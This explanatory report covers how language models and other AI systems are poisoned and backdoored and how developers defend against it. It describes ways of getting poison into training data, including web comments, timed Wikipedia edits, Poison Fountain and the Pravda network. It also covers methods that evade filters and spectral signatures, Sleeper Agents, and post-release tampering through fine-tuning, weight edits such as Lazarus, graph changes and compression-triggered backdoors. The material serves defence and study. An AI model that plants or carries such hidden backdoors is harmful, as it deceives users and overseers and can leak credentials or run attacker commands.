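Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of the training data for English models than it once did. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset. This is only partly reassuring, because a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the dataset.

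### Leaving comments on other people's pages

The same paper examined poisoning through comments posted on ordinary websites, which requires neither buying a domain nor timing an edit. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open datasets, and estimated how many comments would get through each step. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from a page, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of the original pages.

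At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments, assuming that every comment section accepted them. That is feasible with automated tools, but much harder than press accounts suggest. ExecutiveGov, a trade site, reported that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor, but that number comes from experiments in which researchers put the documents directly into the training data.

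Online advertisements were useless for getting poisoned data into Common Crawl, because they appear only after a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them. The figures for comments come from a simulation that replaced existing comments in archived pages. Spam filters and moderators on live sites would presumably stop some poisoned comments.

### What publishers can do, and what they did

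Checking each picture against a published hash, as the NSA recommends, stops split-view poisoning as long as the publisher computed the hashes before the attacker bought the domain.

A strict hash check also discards many harmless pictures. CC-3M, a dataset from 2018, listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded over 60% of the available images. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes slightly, avoids this loss, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that produces the expected hash.

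Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. By 2024, six of the datasets came with published SHA-256 hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Users have to turn the check on, and many would rather keep the data it would reject. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

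The paper's peer reviewers complained that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. Both points were correct, and the attack mainly exposed a weakness in how people were distributing data rather than in cryptography.

Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by copying articles in random order. If a snapshot took 24 hours, an attacker would not know when an article would be copied and would have to keep the edit in place all day. Carlini and colleagues estimate that, with an average review time of 2.5 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and then apply corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime. Lengthening the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50%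 to 90%. Neither measure helps much with articles that few people watch or with false statements that editors find plausible. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots, and the NSA was still warning about the attack in 2025.

Neither remedy is available for Common Crawl, because the web has no trusted original to compare a page with and no body of editors to review changes.

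### Documented cases

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M they found one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, over 4 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The team checked a few thousand of these, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious, though they could have missed a small attack.

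No confirmed case seems to have emerged since. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, still describe domain buying as something an attacker could have done. But people now openly publish poisoned data to protest against AI, and at least one page of deliberately generated nonsense has entered a published training set. The table lists the best-known cases, starting with those that have the strongest evidence that training data changed.

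| Case | Did training data change? | Did it affect a model? | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes crawler trap, 2025 | Yes, by one known page | No sign of it | The page is in a public dataset |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | It reached a web archive that feeds datasets | Unknown | Researchers checked the archived pages |
| Tay, 2016 | Unclear | The chatbot's behaviour changed | Its tweets were public |
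| Nightshade | Probably, but nobody has traced an image | Only in experiments | Download counts and laboratory tests |
| Spam and malware filters | In experiments | In experiments | Published research |
| Pravda network, 2024 onwards | Plausible, but not shown | Chatbots repeated its claims, perhaps through search | Audits of chatbot answers |
| DuckDuckGo's false report of Trump's death, 2026 | No sign of it | The answer was wrong, but probably because of search | The answer linked to a fake news page |

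Website owners install the program Nepenthes to trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, an open dataset of web text, and found one page from the Nepenthes developer's own maze. Its capture time matched that of the copy in Common Crawl to the second. One page in 443 million could hardly affect a model, and Nepenthes exists mainly to waste a crawler's time. Some operators of similar traps also want to spoil the data. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a trap whose makers hope that enough fake text will make scraping unprofitable.

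Poison Fountain is a more direct attempt to damage models. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the project's server, which generates new text or code each time. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of these documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them. Errors included swapped branches in code and a news item about a baseball team that doesn't exist. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own server. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so they may have stored many more.

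Nobody has reported training a model on this material. If someone did, the effect would probably be small, because fourteen documents are a negligible share of the data and their errors vary too much between documents to plant a backdoor.

Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had provoked it into posting offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) counts this as data poisoning. Users did corrupt Tay's behaviour, but it is less clear that they changed its training data, because a chatbot that imitates or repeats what people have just told it could post the same things without any retraining.

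Artists downloaded Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to mislead image generators, 250,000 times within five days of its release. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL produced for a given prompt. Some altered pictures have presumably ended up in training sets. But Zhang and colleagues cite later research in which protections of this kind weakened once the trainer adapted to them or simply enlarged the pictures before training. The downloads are evidence of how artists feel, but no commercial image generator is known to have been damaged by Nightshade.

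Spam and malware filters seem like natural targets because many keep learning from new messages, files and user reports. A spammer with enough accounts could, for example, mark spam as legitimate. The early attacks that NIST lists were research demonstrations. An outsider who sees spam getting through can't tell whether the spammer poisoned the filter or just wrote a message that it misclassified, because only the filter's operator can check which reports went into training.

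### Live search is not training

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt by a state to influence chatbots. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network, a group of over 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The sites published more than 3.6 million articles that year, and later investigators concluded that they were apparently aimed at language models rather than human readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) summarises these findings and cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

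That audit doesn't show that the articles were in any model's training data. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so they can repeat a page that no model has trained on. ExecutiveGov reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing Pravda sites. A link to a source points to live search, though people sometimes take it as proof of poisoning. Better evidence would be a model that repeats the stories with search turned off, or the articles themselves in a training set. Both are plausible, since any crawler could collect the articles from the open web. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, removed the network's domains from their data because of this risk, and they knew of no earlier developer who had filtered out state propaganda in this way.

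A false claim can reach chatbot answers far faster through web search than through training. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a blog post that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim, although Anthropic's Claude did not. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* points out that nobody had retrained these models in the meantime.

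The same mistake appears in reports about r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. They have written that blue whales are orange and that bricks grow into houses if you water them. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answers included a false story from the forum that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) said the language model had "absorbed" the claim. But DuckDuckGo doesn't develop its own models, and its answer linked to a fake local news site, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026). The story gave 7 June as the date of death and appeared in DuckDuckGo's answers the same month, which also suggests that it came from a search rather than from training data.

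The forum's posts could still end up in training data. Reddit has an agreement that lets OpenAI train on its content, and Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the forum obvious satire. A developer who wanted to exclude the posts would have to filter them out.

Data contractors and employees could avoid all these obstacles because they can often write to the training set directly. Well-documented cases of contractors poisoning data are hard to find. A member of Poison Fountain told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work at major American AI companies. Nobody has confirmed this, and the project's method needs no inside access because any website owner can send crawlers to the project's server.

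## Filtering data and training robustly

A developer who has collected poisoned data can still remove it before training, or train in a way that limits its effect. Each defence relies on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from clean data or how much of it there is, and an attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it.

### Ordinary data cleaning

Developers clean web text mainly to get better models. They choose sources, discard duplicates and run classifiers that score each document's quality. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) lists four aims for the filters that Google applied to the 13 trillion tokens behind two of its open models: reducing unsafe text, removing some personal information, keeping test questions out of the training data and making the models less likely to recite sensitive text. Preventing poisoning is not among these aims. The developers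 of TildeOpen are an exception, because they removed the Pravda network's domains.

Source selection works only while the chosen sources stay trustworthy, and attackers can compromise them through expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits. Deduplication catches poisoned text only when an attacker repeats it. Poison Fountain avoids this by generating a new document for every request. In the simulation of planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a deduplication filter made no difference to how many comments got through. Each comment was on a different page, so the documents as a whole presumably didn't match.

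Quality classifiers can catch bad content only if it looks bad. Zhang and colleagues ran code from Poison Fountain through the public filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model. Although 66.5% of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters rejected most text from crawler traps, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised its pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters for Dolma 3 passed only 5.5% of pages with planted comments, but they also passed only 7.2% of pages with natural comments. An attacker therefore has to post more comments but doesn't have to write them in any special way.

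Some developers also have a model rewrite web documents before training on them. In the same study of comments, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from poison that repeated an instruction, but about two thirds of false claims survived, since a faithful rewrite preserves the claim.

Developers may have less reason to filter in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough training, models trained on an unfiltered pool of text beat models trained on any filtered version of it, including one in which a standard set of filters kept only 13% of the text. The experiments covered ordinary low-quality text, not attacks, but a developer who loosens filters for this reason will also let in more poisoned data.

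### Medians

Another approach, robust statistics, uses calculations that a few extreme points can't move far. In the toy spam filter, adding five poisoned messages that scored 100 to 100 ordinary ones that scored 0 raised the threshold from 5 to 7.38. Replacing the mean with the median, the middle value after sorting, prevents this. The median of the 105 scores is the 53rd, which is still 0, so the threshold stays at (0 + 10) / 2 = 5, even if each poisoned message scores a million.

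The defence assumes that the poison is a minority of its class. With 99 poisoned messages, the median is still 0. With 100, half of the class is poison, so the median jumps to 50 and the threshold to 30.

The example is also unusually kind to the median because all the ordinary messages have the same score. If their scores were spread evenly from about −5 to 5, the five poisoned messages would shift the median by 0.25 and the threshold by 0.125. That is a small and bounded effect, but an attacker who only needs to get one borderline message through might be satisfied with it. The bigger difficulty is that a neural network learns millions or billions of weights together, and training has no single average to replace with a median. (Krum, a rule for combining updates in federated learning, applies a related idea to whole updates.)

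### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used tools from robust statistics to find poisoned pictures. Clean photographs differ so much from one another that a few altered pixels don't make a picture an outlier. But a backdoored network has learned to rely on the trigger, so the numbers that its later layers compute from a picture, called the picture's representation, differ sharply between poisoned and clean pictures. The method has seven steps:

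1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the representation R(xᵢ) of every training example xᵢ with that label.
3. Subtract their average, R̄, from each representation.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows.
5. Give each example the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along v.
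6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 pictures that carried a small mark and a wrong label. In most tests the method removed all or nearly all of these. The mark caused the retrained network to misclassify pictures about as rarely as it did a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on unmarked pictures did not fall.

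The method provably works if the average poisoned representation is far enough from the average clean one. A squared distance of 6σ²/p is enough, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction and p is the poison's share of the class. At a share of 5%, the distance is about 11σ. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues were hidden among about 155 million, and at that share the guarantee requires a distance of about 1,900σ. The method may succeed at shorter distances, but rare poison is harder to find this way. Web text also has no labels by which to group the documents.

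Attackers soon found poison that didn't stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on 100 poisoned pictures, with no visible trigger, among 800. The researchers specified which class to search and allowed 135 pictures to be flagged, but in most tests the defence found none of the poison.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed how to hide ordinary backdoors as well. They left the correct labels on some of the pictures with the trigger, so the trigger alone no longer predicted the attacker's label and the network had to use the rest of the picture too. They also used only faint or partial triggers in the training data, a different one for each picture or small group of pictures, and used the full-strength trigger only in the attack itself. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 98% of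 the poison from a simple backdoor but only 10% and 13% from the two new ones, while discarding 4% to 5% of the clean data. After retraining, the new backdoors still worked on 93% and 62% of triggered pictures. SPECTRE, a stronger successor that had removed at least 96% of the poison in six older attacks, removed only 0% and 7% in the new ones. The new attacks became much easier to detect when they used about 1,000 poisoned pictures.

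These results are old and come from small image classifiers, but they still show how quickly a defence can fail once attackers study it. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the developer can inspect the data afterwards with newer methods. But many pretraining filters are public, so an attacker can test a text against them before posting it.

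### Tests on language-model data

Several recent studies measured how well filters find poison in fine-tuning data for language models. The results range from complete success to no better than guessing, depending on the poison.

Perplexity filters remove the text that a language model predicts least well, on the assumption that poison reads less naturally than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on poison hidden in benchmark questions and in training data offered for improving benchmark scores. The poison had lower perplexity than the clean examples under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In a set of tweets, for instance, the median was 59 for poison and 233 for clean text. Removing the most predictable examples instead would have caught far more of the poison, but a developer would have to know in advance to do this, and other poison, such as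 gibberish, is highly unpredictable.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean mathematics examples, then tried to filter them out with three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. With the anomaly detectors set to flag 2% of the examples, most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned ones.

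In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of filtering. They told a model to love a certain person, country or religion and to answer 52,000 everyday requests as briefly as possible. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the subject, and every answer in which another model detected even slight favour towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, a model told to love the United Kingdom defined an API as "A software intermediary." Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when those models came from a different developer.

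The researchers first confirmed that their two filters worked on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. One filter looked for unusual word frequencies. The other used a language model to pick out suspicious themes in a sample of the data and remove the examples that matched them. Against Phantom Transfer, both filters flagged poisoned examples about as often as clean ones, or less often.

| Filter | Poison | Poison caught | Clean data flagged |
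|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Standard backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Word frequency | Phantom Transfer | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge | Standard backdoor | 100% | 6.0% |
| Language-model judge | Phantom Transfer | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| High perplexity | Backdoors in three benchmark datasets | 0–2.8% | At most 5% |
| TraceGuard | 19 poisoned multimodal datasets | 98.4% on average | 5.4% on average |

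A judge given the exact attack method and the favoured subject still caught no more than 5.8%. After this filtering, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, named Ronald Reagan in 64% of answers to questions of the form "Name your favourite ...", compared with 80% after a random tenth of the data had been removed. Spectral signatures, computed with a separate text model, didn't help either. Draganov and colleagues also had another model paraphrase every answer. They describe the benefit as marginal, which is fair for most of their GPT-4.1 results, but paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

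Phantom Transfer requires far more control over the data than attacks that use 250 poisoned documents. Every example was poisoned in the main tests, and the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Even a backdoor version needed half of the dataset to be poisoned. The threat therefore comes from someone who supplies a whole dataset or runs the model that writes one, rather than someone who posts comments on websites. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern in the poisoned examples.

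*TraceGuard* (2026), the filter in the last row, shows that filtering can work well against a wide range of known attacks. It compares relationships among the examples in a dataset, and it caught at least 90% of the poison in each of the 19 datasets. Three rival filters caught between 7% and 47% on average. The tests used multimodal data, however, so they provide little evidence about text alone.

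Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to submit more poisoned documents. If an attacker needs 250 in the final training set, a filter that catches 5% of the poison raises the number to submit from 250 to 263, and one that catches 98.4% raises it to about 15,600. A false-positive rate of 5% would flag about 8 million clean documents out of 155 million. That may be acceptable if the developer can discard them, but reading 8 million flagged documents to find 250 poisoned ones would be impractical.

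### Splitting the data and voting

Partition-and-vote training guarantees that poisoned examples won't change a prediction as long as their number stays below a certain limit, whatever they contain. It doesn't need to detect them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of k groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the k models vote on every input. An example's group depends only on its own content, so adding one poisoned example affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

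Suppose that 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "spam". Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "spam" to "ordinary", which narrows the lead by two. After 19 such changes the vote is 51 to 49, and "spam" still wins. Twenty could produce a tie, which a fixed rule has to break, so 19 is the number that is safe under any such rule. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, the result is safe against

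⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋

added or deleted examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. (Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one version and adds another, possibly in a different group.) The guarantee works in both directions. A developer who sees a vote of 70 to 30 knows that a clean dataset would have given the same answer, provided that the real one contains no more than 19 poisoned additions.

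*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, unless the trigger would work even on models trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. This hardly matters for simple handwritten digits. With 60,000 training images in 1,200 groups of about 50, the vote was right for 95.9% of test images, and half of the test images were provably safe against 448 changes to the training set. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to classify, 50 groups gave 70% accuracy, compared with about 93% for Tran and colleagues' ordinary network, and protected half of the test images against only nine changes. With 1,000 groups, accuracy fell to 45%.

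If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the images without their labels and use only its own group's labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models kept 89% accuracy, and half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. This version doesn't apply to the attacks on web data described above, because they add whole documents.

Withstanding 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes. A developer would therefore need at least 501 models if they always agreed, and about 1,250 if they split 70 to 30. Splitting the training text of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-weight model among 501 models would give each about 520 million tokens, enough to train 26 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. With 1,250 models, each could have only about 10 million weights. If the models each had 13 billion weights instead, they would have far too little text to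 learn from, and every answer would require running 501 of them.

Language models also write text instead of choosing from a short list of answers. Two good replies to the same question seldom match word for word, so the models would have to vote on every token, and the winning token would have to keep its lead each time. Partition-and-vote training can protect a small classifier such as a spam filter, but it doesn't suit the pretraining of large language models. A better voting method may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition-and-vote training is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

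### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. Its purpose is to stop a model from revealing private data, but a limit on one person's data is also a limit on one poisoned example. Training is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

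Here ε is a privacy setting, not the poison rate it stood for in an earlier section. A small ε means that adding or removing an example hardly changes the probabilities, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. To achieve this, developers usually cap each example's contribution to a weight update and then add random noise.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows that differential privacy limits what an attacker can achieve by changing training examples. Let J be the average distance between the trained model and the attacker's goal, on any non-negative scale. When δ = 0, an attacker who changes k examples cannot reduce J below e^(−kε) times its original value. The proof applies the definition of differential privacy k times, once for each changed example. To cut J to a tenth of its original value, the attacker must change at least 24 examples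 if ε is 0.1, and at least two if ε is 2.

The protection therefore fades quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that Google released in 2025, was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each copy of a repeated sequence counts separately. The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues would fill about 410 such sequences, for which the bound is e^(−820), or practically zero. A meaningful bound for 250 examples would need an ε of about 0.004, 500 times stricter than VaultGemma's. The real protection may be better than the bound, since the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than the theory allowed.

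Even an ε of 2 reduces accuracy substantially. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that the share of correct facts in longer answers was 43% with differential privacy against 52% without it on questions about AI, and 40% against 50% on science.

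Differential privacy reduces accuracy less when it is used only in fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports on a model with 2 billion weights that was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Differential privacy at an ε of 3 lowered the model's accuracy from 87% to 79%, and relaxing ε to 8 recovered less than a percentage point. Using it only in fine-tuning protects against poison in the fine-tuning data but not against a backdoor from pretraining.

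### Clean training after poisoning

Training further on clean data takes little compute and doesn't require finding the poison. It works only if the new examples overwrite the planted behaviour. In the experiments described earlier, this happened quickly when the new examples directly contradicted the backdoor, but the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents persisted throughout the further training.

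Safety training with reinforcement learning does not reliably remove backdoors either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The backdoor remained active after training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one set-up the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after this training, though this may have been noise or a result of the models getting better at coding.

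An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. P-Trojan, the method in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), chooses a trigger that makes backdoor examples and clean examples push the model's weights in similar directions. Training on clean data is then meant to reinforce the backdoor instead of erasing it.

A developer who later learns which documents were poisoned can fix the model more reliably by removing them and retraining from a checkpoint saved before the model first saw them. If they were in the pretraining data from the beginning, that means retraining the whole model.

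## Changing a model after it has been trained

An attacker who can't get poison into the training data can instead change the model after the developer publishes it. This is easier than poisoning in some ways, because no filter inspects the attacker's examples, no clean text dilutes them, and the attacker can test the altered model as often as necessary before anyone else sees it. The hard part is getting people to use the altered copy or gaining access to the machine that runs the original.

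The attacker can alter the weights, an accompanying file such as the chat template, or the computation graph, which is the list of operations that turns an input and the weights into an output. The attacker can also alter the weights in a machine's memory without changing the file on disk. In the table, an "ordinary test" measures accuracy on standard questions that don't contain the trigger.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | Does the file's hash change? | Would an ordinary test notice? | Known real attack? |
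|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | A copy of the weights and a rented graphics processor (GPU) | Yes | No, if the trigger is rare | No |
| Direct edits to the weights | A copy of the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Extra operations in the computation graph | A model file that contains the graph | Yes | No | No |
| A backdoor that compression activates | A copy of the weights and a GPU | Not after the attacker publishes the model | Not on the uncompressed model | No |
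| Bit flips in memory | A program on the same hardware as the running model | No | Only after the flip, and only if accuracy drops | No |
| An altered chat template | A copy of the model's files | Yes, for the file that holds the template | No | Yes, in November 2026 |

A hash can reveal that a model file has been changed only if there is an official file to compare it with, and copies that third parties have fine-tuned or compressed usually have none. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to confirm a model's origin before testing its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They reason that testing how a file behaves cannot establish which file it is.

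### Further training

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in an open model is to download it and fine-tune it on examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, fewer than a hundred poisoned examples were often enough, and an attacker who controls the whole dataset can use thousands. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in this way, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Help Net Security reports that the altered model leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

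Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, without having a copy of the weights. The model then complied with many kinds of harmful requests. The altered model stayed in the researchers' account, so an attacker who did the same would still have to persuade others to use it. A safety test would detect a change like this because the harmful behaviour needs no trigger, but a test of general knowledge might not.

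Many people alter models this way openly. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that somebody has removed the model's refusals (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Someone who downloads one gets the change described on the label, but is also trusting a stranger not to have made other changes.

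### Editing weights directly

An attacker can also calculate new values for a few weights without any training. The best-known early example is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security demonstrated in 2023. It used ROME, a method Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for changing single facts in a language model.

ROME treats one matrix W inside the model as a lookup table. A vector k represents a subject, such as "first man who landed on the moon", and the product Wk is a vector from which later layers work out the associated fact. To store another fact, represented by the vector v, ROME replaces W with

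W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1.

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, so the model now returns the new fact. For a different subject k₂, the edit changes the result by (v − Wk)(uᵀk₂). ROME chooses u so that uᵀk₂ is small for typical subjects, which leaves the other facts stored in the model mostly intact.

Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing, and Hugging Face later disabled the model. On a standard test of recognising toxic text, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. The company was promoting a tool for tracing where models come from, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger, but the edit was real. It planted a single falsehood, visible to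 anyone who asked about the moon landing, rather than a backdoor.

In November 2026 the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described Lazarus, an attack that plants a backdoor in neurons that are almost never active in normal use. A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes one number from its inputs. He rewrote the weights of a few such neurons so that a trigger made each one force the model to write a chosen token, and together they could produce a whole command. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which he changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that operates a computer's terminal. The model worked normally on a server for three turns. Then the server returned a routine connection error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

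When Papailiopoulos asked Claude whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it, Claude worked out much of the technique. Researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had AI agents carry out the whole attack. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 a plain description of the backdoor they wanted. The agents chose which weights to edit and designed a trigger that people couldn't see in a picture. They backdoored five small open models that read images, some of them built for content moderation, for under $30 per backdoor. The backdoors had success rates of up to 100%, and the smallest edits changed 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 9,000 in a model with 3 billion.

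Pillar Security, an AI security company, and Fujitsu's European research arm attacked the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. They changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

Even a small edit to the weights changes the file's hash, and anyone with the original weights can subtract one set from the other to see exactly which values differ. Without the original, a few thousand changed values among billions are very hard to find.

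### Changing the computation graph

Some model formats, such as ONNX, store the computation graph with the weights, while others, such as GGUF, rely on the inference engine to supply it. If the file contains the graph, an attacker can add operations that check each input for a trigger and replace the output when it is present. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this attack, which it called ShadowLogic, in 2024 on an image classifier, an object detector and a small language model.

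Fine-tuning doesn't remove a backdoor built from operations added to a model's graph, because it changes the weights and the added operations don't depend on them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes backdoors in a network's design that survive even retraining from scratch, since retraining replaces the weights but keeps the design. A reviewer can find the extra operations by inspecting the graph, although a large graph has thousands of operations and a trigger check can look like ordinary arithmetic.

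### Models that turn harmful when compressed

Most people who run models at home use compressed copies, which store each weight in perhaps 4 bits instead of 16. Compression rounds every weight to one of a few permitted values, and this rounding can activate a backdoor.

Suppose a harmful behaviour starts when the sum of ten weights exceeds 8. If each weight is 0.6, the sum is 6 and the model behaves well. Rounding to whole numbers turns every 0.6 into 1, the sum becomes 10, and the behaviour starts. Real models have far more weights and the rounding is finer, but it can trigger a harmful behaviour in the same way.

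Egashira and colleagues showed how to build such a model in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first trained a model to misbehave, then worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the model within those limits so that it behaved normally when uncompressed, but rounding its weights still produced the harmful model. The attack worked only on simple kinds of rounding at first, but by 2025 researchers had adapted it to GGUF files, which use more complicated rounding.

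Hashes and signatures do not catch this attack, in which the harmful behaviour appears only after the model is compressed. The attacker publishes the uncompressed model with a genuine hash and signature. An honest volunteer then compresses it, which always produces a new file with a new hash. Nobody has tampered with the model since publication, and the volunteer may well have tested the uncompressed version first, but only a test of the compressed copy could reveal the behaviour.

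### Flipping bits in memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. If a program reads the same rows of memory repeatedly at high speed, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets one program change data that belongs to another.

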